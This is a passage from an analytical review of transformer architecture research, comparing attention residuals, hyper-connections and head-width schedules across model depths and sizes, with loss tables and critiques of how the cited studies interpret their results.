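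The lens may understate how much information the model with attention residuals has at each depth. The researchers decoded the next layer's input, a mix of updates that was weighted for that layer's computation rather than for output. The output layer has its own learned vector for choosing among updates, and applying that vector to the updates available at each depth would match the ordinary logit lens more closely.

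### Weaker results from the restricted versions

Neither mHC nor block attention residuals kept improving with depth. mHC did best at 24 blocks. With block attention residuals, the loss reached 2.715 at 20 blocks, then rose to 2.730 at 32, still well below pre-norm's loss.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem with mHC to repeated averaging, which makes streams alike just as attention makes tokens alike. If two streams each kept 90% of their own value and took 10% of the other's at every step, the gap between them would shrink to less than a millionth of its original size over the 64 steps in a 32-block model, unless new updates restored it. To measure this, they multiplied together all of a model's mixing matrices and calculated the effective rank of the product, which is 4 if four streams stay fully distinct and 1 if they merge. The effective rank was 1.44–1.65 for mHC and 2.53–2.81 for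 unconstrained hyper-connections.

With block attention residuals, the earliest layers gave almost no weight to the running sum of their own group and kept reading the embedding instead. This happened in the first 2 blocks of the 16-block model and the first 8 of the 32-block model. Blocks that all read the embedding can't build on each other, so a quarter of the deeper model gained little from being stacked. The researchers had fixed the number of groups at about eight, which made the groups larger in deeper models. A different grouping might work better.

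Results at larger sizes are less clear. With 1.6 billion parameters and 28, 40 or 54 blocks, models with full attention residuals still improved with depth, but those with hyper-connections showed no clear gain. One hyper-connection model with 500 million parameters also became unstable during training. Wang and colleagues suggest that hyper-connections need more careful tuning at larger sizes, and they did not tune the learning rate separately for the 1.6-billion-parameter models. The evidence that hyper-connections help deep models therefore comes mainly from smaller models. The layer-by-layer tests used the 400-million-parameter models, so they don't show how the profile changes with model size.

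### Use in large models

The largest model confirmed to use these designs is Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its developer, Kimi, lists attention residuals as one of the model's two main architectural changes. Wang and colleagues say it uses the block version with about eight groups. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base (2026)*, the technical report for another large model, also describes using the block version, with four transformer blocks in each group.

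Wang and colleagues cite DeepSeek V4 as another model that uses hyper-connections or mHC. A description from DeepSeek itself would be stronger evidence, though DeepSeek researchers did develop mHC.

The adoption of attention residuals shows that developers expect a benefit, but not how the layers behave. Moonshot said that training Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor, but *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* notes that the company credited several changes, including a new attention method and better data. The AliceAI team tested block attention residuals in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, where they lowered the loss by about 0.017. Kimi K3 and AliceAI both use this block version, which takes fewer resources and still accumulates updates within groups of layers, so results for full attention residuals may not carry over to them.

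### Wide heads first, narrow heads later

Researchers can also change how attention is divided into heads at each depth. *Prism Transformer* (Aggarwal, 2026) gives early blocks a few wide heads and later blocks more, narrower ones. Like GPT-2 small, the smallest standard model has 12 blocks, each with 12 heads of width 64. The Prism version has 3 heads of width 256 in each of the first two blocks, 6 heads in each of the next two, 8 in each of the two after that and 12 in each of the last six. The attention matrices stay the same size, so the number of parameters doesn't change.

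Aggarwal trained three models of each kind at each size, using different random seeds. The table gives the average loss and its standard deviation:

| Parameters | Equal heads | Prism | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 3.3748 ± 0.0027 | 3.3604 ± 0.0010 | 0.0144 |
| 354 million | 2.9944 ± 0.0015 | 2.9873 ± 0.0020 | 0.0071 |
| 757 million | 2.8106 ± 0.0002 | 2.8022 ± 0.0013 | 0.0084 |

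The reductions are larger than the variation between runs, so they are probably real, but they lower perplexity by only 0.7% to 1.4%. The advantage roughly halved between the smallest model and the middle one, then rose slightly, although Aggarwal writes that it doesn't shrink as models grow.

To find out whether the heads were doing different work, Aggarwal measured the average distance to earlier tokens in each layer, weighted by attention. The Prism models attended to closer tokens than the standard models in the early blocks and to more distant ones in the middle blocks. The distances converged in the last blocks.

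If "coarse" means global structure, a shift in attention from nearby to distant tokens goes from fine to coarse. Aggarwal describes the late blocks as refining information that earlier blocks have already combined, but attention distance can't test that. Aggarwal also argues that the head schedule caused the shift, because it came where the number of heads reached its standard value. That happened after the sixth block in all three model sizes, so the results don't show whether the shift would move if the schedule changed.

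Aggarwal compared eight schedules in the smallest model. All of them used 12 heads in the last six blocks, and the table adds up the heads over all 12 blocks:

| Heads in the first six blocks | Total heads | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 8, 12, 12, 12 | 125 | 0.0056 |
| 6, 6, 8, 8, 12, 12 | 124 | 0.0065 |
| 4, 4, 8, 8, 12, 12 | 120 | 0.0093 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 12, 12 | 120 | 0.0100 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 12 | 116 | 0.0101 |
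| 3, 3, 6, 6, 12, 12 | 114 | 0.0120 |
| 3, 3, 6, 6, 8, 8 (Prism) | 106 | 0.0143 |
| 2, 2, 4, 4, 8, 8 | 100 | 0.0150 |

Aggarwal concludes that wide heads at the start and a gradual increase in their number both help. But the loss also fell in step with the total number of heads. The standard model has 144, and the fewer heads a schedule had, the better it did, whatever its shape. Differences between neighbouring rows are often no larger than the variation between runs, but the overall trend is clear. A simpler explanation is that 12 heads of width 64 are too many and too narrow for a model of this size. Wider heads can compare tokens in more detail. (The schedule with the lowest loss ran 8.3% more slowly because its widest heads suited the hardware poorly, so Aggarwal chose the next best.)

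### More heads and fewer blocks

Saratchandran, Teney and Lucey (2025), in *Leaner Transformers*, seem to recommend the opposite, since they added heads and removed blocks. ViT-B, a standard image classifier with 12 blocks of 12 heads each, reached 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet with 86.6 million parameters. A version with 7 blocks, 16 heads per block and MLPs half as wide reached 80.4% with 40.1 million. On simple children's stories, a GPT-2 with 4 blocks and 16 heads per block had a loss of 2.41, compared with 2.47 for one with 12 blocks and 12 heads per block.

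The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. In the image classifiers, Saratchandran and colleagues kept each head at width 64, so increasing the number of heads from 12 to 16 raised the total width of attention from 768 to 1,024. Aggarwal kept the total width fixed and divided it into fewer heads.

Saratchandran and colleagues explain their result by how easily attention can be trained. They use the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest to its smallest singular value, because a high ratio slows down training. For a random matrix with $N$ tokens and total width $D$, it is approximately

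$$\kappa \approx \frac{\sqrt{D} + \sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{D} - \sqrt{N}}$$

With 197 tokens, increasing the width from 768 to 1,024 lowers the condition number given by the formula from about 3.1 to 2.6. The formula assumes random, independent entries, which trained attention doesn't have, but the measured condition number also fell when the researchers added heads to ViT-B. The formula includes the total width but not how it is divided, so it can't explain why Prism helps by dividing the same width differently.

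The benefit of fewer blocks suggests that many standard models have more blocks than they can use well. It agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that ordinary pre-norm models did worse when made deeper and narrower. Saratchandran and colleagues tested models with up to about 200 million parameters. They didn't compare what the blocks computed, so their shorter models could be refining a representation in fewer, larger steps or composing features in fewer stages.

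Neither study gives much support to a coarse-to-fine explanation. The gains are consistent with a better allocation of attention width, and the Prism experiments don't separate the effect of the heads' order from that of their number. Training two more models would separate them. One would reverse the schedule, with narrow heads early and wide ones late. The other would use 8 heads of width 96 in every block, or 96 heads in total, slightly fewer than in any schedule Aggarwal tested. If both matched Prism, the order across depth wouldn't matter. If Prism beat both, early blocks would seem to benefit especially from wide heads, but the reason could still be that these blocks combine nearby words, rather than that they form a rough version of the final representation.
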